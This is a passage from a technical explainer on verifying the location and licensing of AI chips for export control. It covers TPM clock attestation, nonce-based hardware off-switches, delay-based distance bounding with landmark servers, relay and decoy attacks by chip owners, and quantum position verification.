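| Clock | Milliseconds, carried over from one start to the next | Software can set it forward but not back. Clearing the module for a new owner returns it to zero |
| resetCount | Number of full resets | Each full reset adds one |
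| restartCount | Number of lesser interruptions, such as suspending and resuming, since the last full reset | Each interruption adds one. A full reset returns it to zero |
| Safe | Whether Clock might be repeating earlier values | An abrupt power loss switches it off until the module next saves Clock |

Clock shows the date and time only if software sets it to match the calendar. In the sample output in *tpm2_gettime(1)*, the tpm2-tools manual for a program that issues the command, Time and Clock are both 13,673,142 milliseconds, or about 3.8 hours since zero. A related command reads the same values without signing them, which suits the server's own operating system but would be no use to the regulator.

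The counters reveal a restart after a power failure. If Monday's report has a resetCount of 7 and Tuesday's has 8, the module restarted in between, even if its Clock is now accurate. For some signing keys, the module disguises the counts by adding a fixed number to protect the user's privacy, but a verifier can still see that they have changed. The Trusted Computing Group argues that an owner gains little by clearing the module to reset Clock to zero, because clearing it also makes the time-stamping key inaccessible, provided that nobody was able to copy the key.

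The Safe flag warns when Clock may repeat times the module has already reported. This can happen after an abrupt power loss, because Clock resumes from its last saved value. Frequent writing wears out some kinds of permanent memory, so the specification allows up to 2²² milliseconds, about 70 minutes, between saves. After an abrupt power loss, the module switches Safe off until the next save. An orderly shutdown avoids the repetition by saving the exact value first.

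Clock has to advance within 15 per cent of the true rate, which allows an error of 3.6 hours a day, thousands of times the drift of an ordinary crystal. Software may then adjust the rate to bring it closer to true time, but someone with the owner's authorisation could misuse this adjustment to make the module run as much as 32.5 per cent fast or slow. In an office, the owner is the company's IT department, and the specification treats someone who misuses its authorisation as an attacker. In the Malaysian data centre, the company under inspection has that authorisation from the start.

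If the two daily reports have the same reset counts and Time has advanced by exactly 24 hours, the regulator can conclude that the module did not reset and kept the right time on average. Timestamps from the middle of the day could still be wrong by nearly four hours if the owner slowed the module for twelve hours and then sped it up. Hourly checks would cut the possible error to about ten minutes. Clock gives even less assurance than Time, because software can let it fall behind and move it forward when a challenge arrives. The specification allows system software to keep Clock slow on purpose and correct it only when somebody needs an attestation.

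The Trusted Computing Group makes two modest but useful promises about a PC's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which hold even if the PC's software is hostile. The TPM will put events in the right order if they are more than a millisecond apart and no reset intervened, and nobody can forge a timestamp for a time in the past without the TPM's report showing that Clock may be stale. Both promises assume that nobody attacks the TPM physically, which the regulator cannot take for granted. The TPM is also usually on the server's motherboard, so its signature would look the same after the owner had taken out the GPUs and sold them.

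### Timestamps in place of a challenge

A nonce works only if the verifier sends a request and the chip is reachable at that moment. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz and colleagues, describes two other ways to show that evidence is fresh. The device can include a timestamp from a clock that the verifier trusts and that is synchronized with the verifier's own. Or a central service can regularly send every device a new value, called an epoch ID, and each device includes the latest one in its report, which shows that the report was made after that ID was issued. One broadcast can serve all 2,000 chips, but reports can be dated only to within the interval between broadcasts.

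Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation (TUDA), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses the timestamp approach with a TPM. It is for devices that send reports without being asked, which could suit a data centre that refuses incoming connections. The device must first link the TPM's clock to the calendar date and time using a time-stamping authority, a service that signs the data it receives together with the current date and time.

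1. The module signs a reading *C*₁.
2. The authority signs that reading together with the civil time *A*.
3. The module signs a second reading, *C*₂, together with the authority's answer.

The authority must have acted after the first reading and before the second, so the module's clock read between *C*₁ and *C*₂ at time *A*. Its offset was therefore between *C*₁ − *A* and *C*₂ − *A*. The reasoning is the same as in the regulator's exchange, except that here the chip's two readings enclose the outside time. Later reports can include just a signed module time, which a verifier can convert to a date using this offset.

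The conversion becomes less accurate with every hour after the link. If the verifier relies only on the 15 per cent limit, a report made an hour after the link has an uncertainty of about nine minutes, and one made a day after it has an uncertainty of 3.6 hours. A second link limits the possible dates further. Suppose the module is linked on Monday and again on Tuesday. If it has not reset and its time only moves forward, a report whose reading falls between those of the two links must have been made between them, whatever the clock's rate was. The Trusted Computing Group recommends occasional outside signatures on the module's time so that a verifier can estimate the dates of other entries. For a regulator who wants to date a computation, frequent links would probably help more than a better crystal.

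### Time inside an enclave

An enclave is a form of trusted execution environment. Birkholz and colleagues note that its only available clock is often outside the protected part, where the owner's operating system can set it.

The enclave can ask a distant time server instead. It sends a nonce and receives a signed time *A*. When the answer arrives, the enclave knows that the time is *A* or later. To know how much later, it must measure its wait with a counter of its own. If the counter is reliable and measures a wait of *w*, the time is at most *A* + *w*. But if the operating system can alter or stop the counter, the enclave can't put an upper limit on the time, and it can't distinguish an answer that the owner held back for a week from one that took 40 milliseconds. Even a correct reading can be out of date when the enclave acts on it, because the operating system may pause the enclave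 after it reads the time.

Enclaves on several machines could compare times, which would expose a single faulty clock. This helps a cloud customer who suspects one server. It helps the regulator much less, because one owner controls all the machines and the connections between them, and could delay them all together.

An enclave that can establish only the earliest possible current time can refuse to open a file before 1 June, but it cannot enforce a 1 June expiry date because the owner can withhold evidence that the date has passed.

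### When a chip needs its own clock

The server's clock is enough to check freshness or distance, although a trusted clock on the chip would also allow one-way timing. The chip needs its own way to keep time when it has to enforce a rule itself and has no outside source of time.

One such rule is a region lock, under which a chip stops working, or works more slowly, if it has not recently confirmed its location. IAPS points out that such a chip could need reliable timekeeping to measure how long ago it last did so, which requires only the elapsed time, not the date. Over a 30-day limit, a 20 ppm drift would shift the deadline by 52 seconds, and even the TPM's 15 per cent would shift it by only four or five days. Power loss matters more than the crystal's accuracy. The owner gains no extra computing time from a counter that stops while the chip is off, but does gain it from one that goes backwards.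 The Trusted Computing Group accepts that somebody who controls a TPM's power can in effect stop Clock, so that a time limit based on it never arrives. It suggests limiting restarts as well, for example by allowing access for 20 minutes or two reboots, whichever comes first.

The other common case is a licence that expires. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a clock calibrated to actual time, partly because it would stop owners from collecting licences and using them all at once. The clock would have to keep running through reboots, shipping and storage, so they suggest a battery inside the protective enclosure. It would also have to resist attempts to change its rate through temperature or the power supply. They propose sensors that trigger a response to anomalies, such as deleting the chip's private keys. A failed cooling system could also trigger this drastic response, so an operator would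 want to know how often it would happen by accident. Some satellite-based methods of finding a chip's location may also need a secure clock nearby, to recognise old signals that are being replayed.

### Licences that run out without a clock

A licence can also run out after a certain amount of work. In an earlier scheme of James Petrie's, which O'Gara and colleagues summarise, each licence carries a chip's identity number and a serial number, and the chip rejects serial numbers lower than the last one it used. A meter measures the work by counting clock cycles, the ticks that drive the chip's calculations. This avoids much of the trouble with measuring time, because an owner who slows the oscillator to make a licence last longer gets correspondingly less work from the chip per hour. But an owner could obtain ten licences in advance and use them in order, long after the regulator would have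 refused to issue another.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) closes most of this gap by having the chip send the challenge. It proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. The block generates a random nonce and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

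An old licence fails because it contains the wrong nonce. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one from an earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵. He assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years. Those inputs give 3.65 trillion earlier licences, a tenth of the number he uses, so the chance is closer to 10⁻²⁶.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a holder who cuts the power loses whatever was left on the licence, whereas with a TPM cutting the power can gain the holder some time. This loss is perhaps the design's most attractive feature for the Malaysian regulator, because a smuggler would normally have to switch a chip off to move it, and the chip would then need a new licence at its destination.

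| | Licence with an expiry date | Numbered licence for an amount of work | Petrie's nonce-based licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a trusted clock on the chip | Yes | No | No |
| Can the owner save licences for later? | Only until the date | Yes | Hardly, since each fits only one nonce |
| Effect of leaving the chip idle | Uses up the licence | None | None |
| Effect of a power cut | None, if the clock has its own battery | None, if the count survives | Wipes out the allowance |

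A block with no clock cannot make a licence expire on a set date. Petrie recommends licences valid for several days, so that a broken network connection doesn't disable honest customers' chips. Without a clock, the block can only approximate this with an allowance large enough for several days of full use. On a chip that runs at a tenth of its capacity, a three-day allowance would last a month. That is tolerable if the aim is to limit large training runs, which use chips heavily, but it would not satisfy a treaty that required all work to stop on a particular day.

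The block stores only the authoriser's public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract from it. But anyone who obtained the authoriser's private key could unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign and using different keys for different batches. He estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an H100-sized chip. The design exists only on paper and is meant for future chips, so it would not cover those already in Malaysia. Each renewal would also send about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, which operators of isolated networks may refuse to allow.

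One of Petrie's variants does depend on timekeeping. In case cryptography fails, he proposes that some blocks rely on a long list of secret bits shared with the authoriser. Each licence reveals some of the bits, so after five years an attacker might need only about 2²⁵ guesses to forge one. Petrie adds a one-second delay to each attempt, which stretches the guessing to about a year. The block times this delay with its own oscillator, so if an attacker could run the oscillator ten times too fast, the guessing would take only about five weeks.

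## How response time limits a chip's distance

The regulator can use a landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place, to set an upper bound on its distance from chip 4471. The server sends the chip a nonce, times the reply on its own clock, and calculates the bound from the delay, so the method doesn't use the chip's clock.

Suppose the chip is a distance *D* from the landmark in a straight line, and no signal between them can exceed a speed *v*. The chip can't sign a nonce it has not received, so the nonce needs at least *D*/*v* to get there, and the signature needs at least *D*/*v* to get back. If the chip spends a time *p* preparing its answer, the round-trip time *R* is at least 2*D*/*v* + *p*. Since *p* can't be negative,

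*D* ≤ *v* × *R* / 2.

This distance bound holds even if the signal takes longer in one direction than in the other, because both trips cover at least *D*.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 150 km to the bound on the chip's distance at vacuum speed, or 100 km at fibre speed. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but the fibre figure is valid only if the message stays in fibre the whole way, since a radio or laser link would be faster.

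On a map, the bound is a circle around the landmark, and the chip could be anywhere inside it. Detours and congestion make the circle larger than necessary. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to a server in New York that travelled 11,050 km via Stockholm and Munich, although Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart. It also found that round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, 356 milliseconds gives a bound of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a round trip of more than 200 milliseconds cannot rule out any location.

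### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

IAPS works through an example in which a Japanese company buys a chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Using published delays between data centres, it puts the one-way time at 4.665 milliseconds for a chip in Tokyo and 24.24 milliseconds for one the company has resold to Shanghai. The landmark would measure the round trip, which takes about twice as long, and halve it.

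| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| One-way time to Osaka | 4.665 ms | 24.24 ms |
| True distance | about 400 km | about 1,360 km |
| Bound at fibre speed | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Bound at vacuum speed | about 1,400 km | 7,272 km |

IAPS uses the fibre figures and concludes that the first chip is not in China. This is correct, but the 933 km circle stops less than 30 km short of the nearest part of China, the eastern tip of Jilin province, which is about 960 km from Osaka. The 1,400 km circle includes Shanghai, so someone who doubted that the message had stayed in fibre could not use this reply to rule out China.

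Even the smaller circle covers part of North Korea and touches Russia's Pacific coast near Nakhodka. IAPS considers a North Korean location extremely unlikely, because the country's network connections are so poor that a chip there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about networks and doesn't follow from the distance bound.

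IAPS treats a slow reply like the second chip's as grounds for further investigation. The delay does not prove that the chip is in China, because a circle of 4,848 km around Osaka also contains all of Japan, and an honest owner in Tokyo with a bad connection could produce the same delay.

### The time a chip spends computing

So far the regulator has treated the whole round-trip time as travel time. If the chip spent 3 milliseconds of it signing, the bound at fibre speed is 300 km larger than necessary. Overestimating the distance is the safer error, and it would hardly matter near Kuala Lumpur, which is far from China.

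The fingerprint test that Tee and Happel ran on H200s takes about 2.9 seconds. If the regulator counted all of that time as travel, the bound would be 290,000 km, or three-quarters of the way to the Moon. The regulator would have to subtract the expected computing time, *p*, and use *D* ≤ *v*(*R* − *p*)/2. This bound also assumes that nobody can make the chip finish in less than *p*. A 1 per cent variation in computing time allows 2,900 km of slack. To reduce that to 100 km, the regulator would need to know the shortest possible run time to within a millisecond, or one part in 2,900.

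*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) avoids this problem by keeping the slow cryptography out of the timed exchange. Applied to a chip and a landmark, the protocol works as follows.

1. Before any timing starts, the chip chooses a string of secret random bits and sends the landmark a commitment to them. The commitment fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The landmark sends one random bit and starts timing. The chip compares it with the first of its secret bits and immediately returns 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. They repeat this for every bit in the string.
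3. When the timing is over, the chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. The landmark checks the commitment, the answers and the signature.

The time the chip takes to sign, even if it is a full second, doesn't affect the distance bound because signing isn't part of the timed exchange. In each timed round, the chip makes only one comparison, which takes a simple circuit a tiny fraction of a microsecond. A chip that was too far away could answer in time only by sending its bit before the landmark's bit arrived, and it would be wrong half the time. Over 30 rounds, its chance of getting every answer right is about one in a billion.

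Protocols of this kind suit short, direct links. On the internet, a single delayed message among the 30 would spoil the measurement. But an internet message can carry many bits, so a landmark could send 128 at once and the chip could compare them with 128 committed bits in one step. The chip would still need a way to answer quickly, and messages would still pass through its host server. At fibre speed, 10 microseconds of handling would add about 1 km to the measured distance, and 10 milliseconds would add 1,000 km.

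More simply, the chip could time its own work, from the nonce's arrival to the reply's departure, and include the result in what it signs. The regulator would then subtract this time from the round trip. An ordinary crystal is accurate enough, since an error of 20 parts per million over 2.9 seconds is 58 microseconds, or about 6 km. However, the regulator would have to trust the reported time. A chip that overstated it by 10 milliseconds would shrink the bound by 1,000 km, perhaps enough to exclude the country it was really in. The regulator can avoid relying on the chip's timing by subtracting nothing.

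### Why the landmark should do the timing

In one version of the scheme that IAPS describes, the chip sends the current time to the landmark, which compares it with the time of arrival. This requires only a one-way message instead of a round trip, but the result depends on both the chip's clock and the landmark's. A chip whose clock is fast appears nearer than it is, because its message seems to have left later than it did.

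A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million can gain 72 milliseconds in an hour. The signal travels only one way here, so at fibre speed each millisecond of clock error changes the measured distance by 200 km, and 72 milliseconds changes it by 14,400 km. An error that large would often be obvious, because messages would seem to arrive before they were sent. A clock that is only 5 milliseconds fast is more dangerous, because it takes 1,000 km off the measured distance and the result still looks plausible.

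The landmark could first measure the chip's clock offset and correct for it, but only to within half a round-trip time. If the delays stay the same, a later one-way message limits the chip's distance only to *v* × *R*, twice the bound the round trip already gave. One-way timing is better only if the chip has an accurate clock that does not need to be set over the same connection.

With round-trip timing, a constant offset in the landmark's clock cancels out. Drift also has little effect, since an error of 20 parts per million over a 40-millisecond round trip comes to less than a microsecond, or about 80 metres.

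### Where to put the landmarks

If a landmark is *d* km from the nearest forbidden territory, a chip's reply to it shows that the chip is outside forbidden territory only if the round trip takes less than 2*d*/*v*. The table applies this limit to landmarks in four cities, using approximate straight-line distances.

| Landmark | Territory to exclude | Distance | Longest round trip at fibre speed | Longest round trip at vacuum speed |
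|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | China (Hainan) | 1,870 km | 18.7 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Tokyo | China | 1,080 km | 10.8 ms | 7.2 ms |
| Osaka | China | 960 km | 9.6 ms | 6.4 ms |
| Seoul | China | 350 km | 3.5 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Seoul | North Korea | 40 km | 0.4 ms | 0.27 ms |

The Malaysian regulator has an easy case, because even a landmark in Singapore would probably be close enough to rule out Hainan. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot's *CPV* cites an estimate that internet traffic covers distance at about four-ninths of the speed of light, or 133 km per millisecond, so a message would take about 4.5 milliseconds to travel the 300 km from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur and back. That response time would place the chip within 450 km of the landmark at fibre speed, or 675 km at vacuum speed. Both bounds exclude Hainan, but neither shows that the chip is in the licensed building, or even in Malaysia.

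South Korea is much harder. If a chip in the south of the country took 10 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Seoul, its response time would show only that it was within 1,000 km of the landmark, assuming fibre speed, and that range includes a good deal of China. Ruling out North Korea would require a reply to the Seoul landmark within 0.4 milliseconds, which is possible only for a chip in or very near the city.

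At the typical internet speed, an honest chip passes if it is less than two-thirds of *d* from the landmark under the fibre rule, or less than four-ninths of *d* under the vacuum rule. For Osaka, these limits are 640 km and about 430 km. Tokyo is 400 km away and should pass both tests, but the measured delay corresponds to only 86 km per millisecond, so it fails the vacuum test.

After trying the calculation on real delays, IAPS expected such false alarms to be frequent at vacuum speed, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". This is an informal estimate, and the rate would depend heavily on how near the landmarks were. The rate also applies more to sites than to individual chips. The 2,000 GPUs near Kuala Lumpur share a connection, so they would tend to pass or fail together, and a bad connection would probably lead to one investigation instead of a thousand. That is easier for the regulator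 to handle, although the same honest data centre could fail month after month.

The landmark can avoid some false alarms by repeating the test. Every valid reply gives a true upper bound on the chip's distance, so the regulator can use the fastest of a hundred replies. This removes most of the delay from temporary congestion, but not the delay from an indirect cable route. IAPS also mentions having the landmarks measure the delays between one another and adjust for the local network. That should reduce false alarms, but it gives an estimate of the distance instead of a limit, so a chip with an unusually fast connection could be outside the circle.

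IAPS thinks a few dozen landmarks worldwide would be enough to show that a chip is not in a restricted country. Regions far from China and Russia would need only several each, while East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city. IAPS estimates that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Even at the top of those ranges, 36 servers would cost about $810,000 over three years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. That goal is more ambitious because it requires finding a chip's approximate location, not just ruling out restricted countries.

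### Combining several landmarks

With several landmarks, the chip has to be inside all of their circles, and the area where the circles overlap may be much smaller than any one circle. But one nearby landmark can narrow down the chip's location more than a dozen distant ones.

The tests by Alpay and Alpay on rented GPUs illustrate this. In the early attempt that could not rule out Reykjavik, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. For the B200, the nearest point received its answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which gave a radius of 79 km. The V100 had no point that close, so its smallest circle had a radius of 298 km.

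The regulator also has to know where the landmarks are. One of the 169 landmarks that timed the B200 reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered location. Its owner had presumably registered it in the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it disagreed with the other 168, but a regulator relying on that landmark alone would have put the GPU in the wrong region. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) proposes signed timing messages and a calculation method that still works when a large fraction of the participants are dishonest.

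### Tests with known locations

Abdou and colleagues tested how well landmarks can check whether a computer is inside a given region. They used 80 machines in the United States and Canada that belonged to PlanetLab, a network for internet experiments. Three machines at a time acted as landmarks, and the rest claimed to be at the centre of the triangle between them. The test used 34 triangles, the largest about the size of Spain. Of the 2,447 claims, 146 came from machines that were inside the triangle.

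The method estimates one-way times because the delay can be very different in each direction of an internet connection. Between two of the machines, about 950 km apart, the typical delay was 30 milliseconds one way and 16 the other. At fibre speed, the faster direction alone would limit the distance to 3,200 km, while half the round trip would limit it to 4,600 km. In 13 per cent of the 80 pairs of machines, the faster direction took less than half as long as the slower.

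To measure one direction without trusting the client's clock, landmark A sends the client a signed timestamp, and the client forwards it to landmarks B and C. B subtracts the timestamp from its own clock and obtains the travel time from A through the client to B. The landmarks take turns at this and keep the faster direction for each pair. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the shorter one-way times between the client and each landmark, then

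*a* + *b* = *m*₁, *b* + *c* = *m*₂, *a* + *c* = *m*₃,

where *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the measured times. Solving these gives *a* = (*m*₁ + *m*₃ − *m*₂)/2, and similarly for *b* and *c*. Only the landmarks' clocks matter, though they have to agree with one another to about a millisecond.

The landmarks then use the times as lengths. Lines from a point inside a triangle to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to that of the original. If the point is outside, the three areas add up to more. Abdou and colleagues allowed some tolerance for network irregularity and repeated the measurement 600 times for each claim.

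The method wrongly rejected about 12 per cent of the honest machines and wrongly accepted about 9 per cent of the dishonest ones. Most mistakes happened near the edges of the triangle, and leaving out honest machines close to an edge reduced the error rates to about 2 and 1 per cent. The method also rejected 97 per cent of the false claims from machines more than 200 km from where they claimed to be. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that 100 repetitions did almost as well as 600, but using only 10 roughly doubled the error rates.

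These results are encouraging for a regulator who wants to know which region a chip is in, but they probably overstate the method's accuracy. Abdou and colleagues chose the best tolerance for each triangle using the same machines on which they then counted the errors. North America's dense, well-connected networks probably helped too. An area test that depends on tolerances is also a statistical judgement, so a pass is weaker evidence than a distance bound.

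*Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) describes a related method for web servers. It too uses three landmarks, but it times ordinary round trips and keeps the fastest. In a test with 20 landmarks in North America, it confirmed 81 of 83 university websites at their true locations. Both failures were in an area with few landmarks and involved the same very slow machine. It also rejected all 100 false claims, but those servers were far from the landmarks, in Europe, East Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

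The server method subtracts 5 milliseconds from each round trip to a website to allow for delays at the edges of the network, which helps to avoid false alarms. A regulator who did the same with a distance bound would shorten it by 500 km based on an average delay. An owner with an unusually good connection might have less delay than that, so the chip could be farther away than the shortened bound.

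### From web servers to an H100

The regulator needs the reply to come from the GPU itself. IAPS thinks Nvidia could probably enable this on existing chips with a firmware update. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

Neither IAPS nor AI Frontiers describes a working H100 prototype or says how long an H100 takes to return a signed reply. The experiments above cover only parts of the system. Abdou and colleagues timed ordinary computers, Alpay and Alpay timed the server that housed the B200, and Tee and Happel ran their test on H200s without trying to locate them. If signing took 5 milliseconds, a chip in Kuala Lumpur would still pass easily with a landmark in the same city, but the chip in Tokyo would fail with the landmark in Osaka because its round trip would rise from 9.3 to 14.3 milliseconds, above the limit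 of 9.6. A prototype would show whether the regulator could use ordinary signed reports or would need something closer to Brands and Chaum's fast exchange.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, include delay-based checks among the measures that could be ready in about a year. They rate the likely effectiveness as high but classify the method as "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify exports. They would use it as a routine first check, followed by video or on-site inspections if something looked wrong. They see the period before installation as the main gap, because a chip in a shipping container or warehouse has no power and cannot respond. For those weeks, the regulator would still depend on shipping records.

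## How far the location evidence holds against an adversary

A landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends chip 4471 a nonce and receives a correctly signed reply 5 milliseconds later. At fibre speed, this gives a distance bound of 500 km. An official could report the result in any of three ways:

- A copy of chip 4471's private key is within 500 km.
- Chip 4471 is within 500 km.
- The work that the owner says chip 4471 is doing runs within 500 km.

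The reply's timing establishes only where the key can be. To infer the chip's location from the key's, the regulator has to know that the key exists only on that chip. The reply contains no evidence of what the chip is doing, so the regulator needs to get that separately.

### Relays and decoys

An owner who has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, might leave a relay at the licensed address. As long as nobody can copy the key, the relay can't sign the nonce itself. It would have to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds in fibre. The regulator's upper bound on the chip's distance would therefore be at least 2,500 km, which is correct and doesn't rule out China.

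Relays defeat systems that check a reply without timing it. Car thieves use them to open keyless cars while the key is inside the owner's house. Researchers who study distance bounding call this attack "mafia fraud". The device with the key follows the protocol, and an intruder relays messages between it and the verifier. In "terrorist fraud", the device helps an accomplice near the verifier pass the test.

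In the Malaysian case, the owner is the adversary, and the chip can be trusted as long as it runs only the manufacturer's logic. Brands and Chaum's fast exchange would depend on that condition more than an ordinary signed reply does. The chip uses secret bits in its timed answers and signs later, so if it disclosed those bits early, it could be far away when it signed. With an ordinary signed reply, the landmark times the signature itself.

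A decoy is more dangerous than a relay because it can answer on its own from the licensed address while the chips, or the work, are somewhere else.

| What stays in Kuala Lumpur | What is elsewhere | What the owner needs | What the regulator wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary server holding copied keys | All 2,000 GPUs | Every GPU's private key | The GPUs are in Malaysia |
| Server motherboards with their TPMs | The GPUs | A scheme that accepts the TPM's signature | The GPUs are in Malaysia |
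| The 2,000 GPUs, standing idle | A customer's work | Other GPUs abroad | The work runs in Malaysia |

The H100 avoids the motherboard problem because its key is in the GPU's own silicon and moves with the GPU. Leaving GPUs idle would not breach an export licence that only restricts where the chips are. But a hospital that has to keep its patient records in Malaysia could receive accurate location evidence for the GPUs it rents there while its provider left them idle and processed the records abroad.

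Alpay and Alpay recognise that a GPU in a forbidden place could pass its challenges to a compliant machine elsewhere. To counter this, they tie the reply to the pattern of delays inside the registered GPU, which another machine would not reproduce. However, a full measurement of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, which is too slow for a useful distance bound, and the quick replies they timed came from the server rather than the GPU.

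### The impossibility theorem

A regulator could try to check an exact position without a landmark on the spot by surrounding it with landmarks and combining their timings. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) reports that earlier protocols of this kind were proven secure against a single attacker, but that several attackers working together could break them. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that, in the standard model of cryptography, no protocol based on ordinary messages, however hard its mathematical puzzles, can verify a position if the colluding devices know everything that an honest device there would know.

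For example, two verifiers, A and B, are 600 km apart, and a device claims to be halfway between them. Both verifiers send a random number at the same moment, and the device must combine the two numbers and return the result to both. If signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 300 km per millisecond, an honest device receives both numbers after 1 millisecond, and its answers reach the verifiers 2 milliseconds after the start.

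Suppose that nobody is at the halfway point, but one colluder is 150 km from A and another is 150 km from B. The colluder near A receives A's number after 0.5 milliseconds and B's after 1.5. Its answer takes another 0.5 milliseconds to reach A, so it arrives after 2 milliseconds. The colluder near B answers B in the same time, so neither verifier detects that the halfway point is empty.

The colluders succeed because each can copy a number and still pass it on to the other, and because both can calculate the answer. If the answer needs a signature from a key that exists only in chip 4471, only the colluder holding the chip can produce it. Suppose that is the colluder near A. Its answer to A is on time, but B's number takes 1.5 milliseconds to reach the chip and the signed answer takes another 1.5 milliseconds to get back, so B receives it one millisecond late.

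An uncopyable key doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the colluders face no such obstacle. *Private proofs of when and where* (2026) lists trusted hardware as one way to make position verification possible, along with quantum communication and limits on how much data the colluders can store. Chandran and colleagues designed protocols based on a storage limit, but *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) describes that setting as relatively hard to justify in practice.

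If the owner does have copies of the keys, the theorem applies in full. Timing would still confine the colluders to a region around the verifiers, because they have to be close enough to exchange the challenges and answer in time, as Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*. But this locates only the machines that can answer, and the GPUs could be anywhere.

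### What quantum position verification adds

Quantum position verification tries to stop the colluders without relying on a secret key. It uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, such as the polarisation of a single photon, so a colluder can't both keep the photon and send it on.

*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* showed that colluders can still break any such quantum protocol if they share enough entanglement, a link between particles that makes their measurements agree more closely than any prearranged plan could. Every quantum scheme therefore has to assume some limit on the colluders. Kavuri and colleagues assume limited entanglement, but a scheme could instead assume limited computing resources.

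*Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment, from the bank JPMorganChase and the company Qunnect. The experiment used the following procedure.

1. The device whose position is in question creates a pair of entangled photons. It keeps one and sends the other through a fibre to verifier A.
2. Verifiers A and B each send a random number, timed so that both numbers reach the claimed position together.
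3. The two numbers determine how the device must measure its photon. It sends the result to both verifiers.
4. The verifiers check the timing and compare the results with A's measurements of the other photons.

Many photons get lost in the fibre, but A can safely ignore those rounds because A's detector registers a photon, or fails to, before anyone can know which measurement the numbers will select. Losses inside the device still matter. Over about 260,000 usable rounds, collected in 22 minutes, the device detected 19.96 per cent of its photons, just above the required 19.86 per cent. The result placed it within 58 metres of one verifier and 65 metres of the other.

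The security claim is narrow because Kon and colleagues allowed a cheater a 1 per cent chance of passing and assumed the cheater would use the same strategy in every round. Without that assumption, they would need faster switching equipment at the verifier and about 500 million rounds, or roughly a month of data collection at the same rate. Their challenges were also only four bits long. They expect better hardware to bring the time below a second and special low-loss fibre to extend the range beyond 100 km, but have not yet demonstrated either.

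Two other recent experiments made different compromises. Kavuri and colleagues placed their verifiers 195 metres apart and did not have to trust the quantum equipment. They confined the device to a volume about 4.5 times smaller than ordinary timing with the same delays could achieve against colluders, but they assumed that the colluders had almost no entanglement before each trial. *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026) describes a test that used weak laser pulses, with a verifier about 0.98 km away on each side of the device. All five trials succeeded with a range of 74.3 metres.

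None of these experiments located an AI chip. Kon and colleagues mention export controls and treaty inspections as possible uses, but a GPU cannot create or measure entangled photons. The data centre would therefore need a separate quantum device. The regulator would learn where that device was, but would still need a key or some other identifier to connect the device with chip 4471. The method could help prove that some trusted equipment is in the building, but it does not solve the decoy problem.

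### Added delay

An owner can always make a reply slower. If the data centre near Kuala Lumpur normally answers a landmark in Singapore in 4.5 milliseconds, the owner could delay the reply to 30 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the radius of the circle that bounds the chip's location would grow from 450 km to 3,000 km, and the circle would then include Hainan and Shenzhen. The chip would still be inside it, because added delay can only enlarge the circle. Adding delay therefore can't produce a false proof that the chip is near the landmark.

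Adding delay can make the result inconclusive, which may be all a smuggler needs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the hardware is in a restricted country when the timings can't rule that out. IAPS similarly proposes a fixed time limit. Either rule would remove most of the benefit of adding delay, but would burden honest owners with poor connections. An attacker could also flood the landmarks with so much traffic that they couldn't take measurements, leaving every owner in the region without evidence.

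Adding delay is more useful to an adversary against methods that estimate location from typical network speeds, because these methods treat a slow reply as a sign of distance. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which extra delay moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Shorter moves were harder to detect. The percentage may not apply to current networks, but the weakness comes from using an estimate instead of a bound.

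### Private fast links

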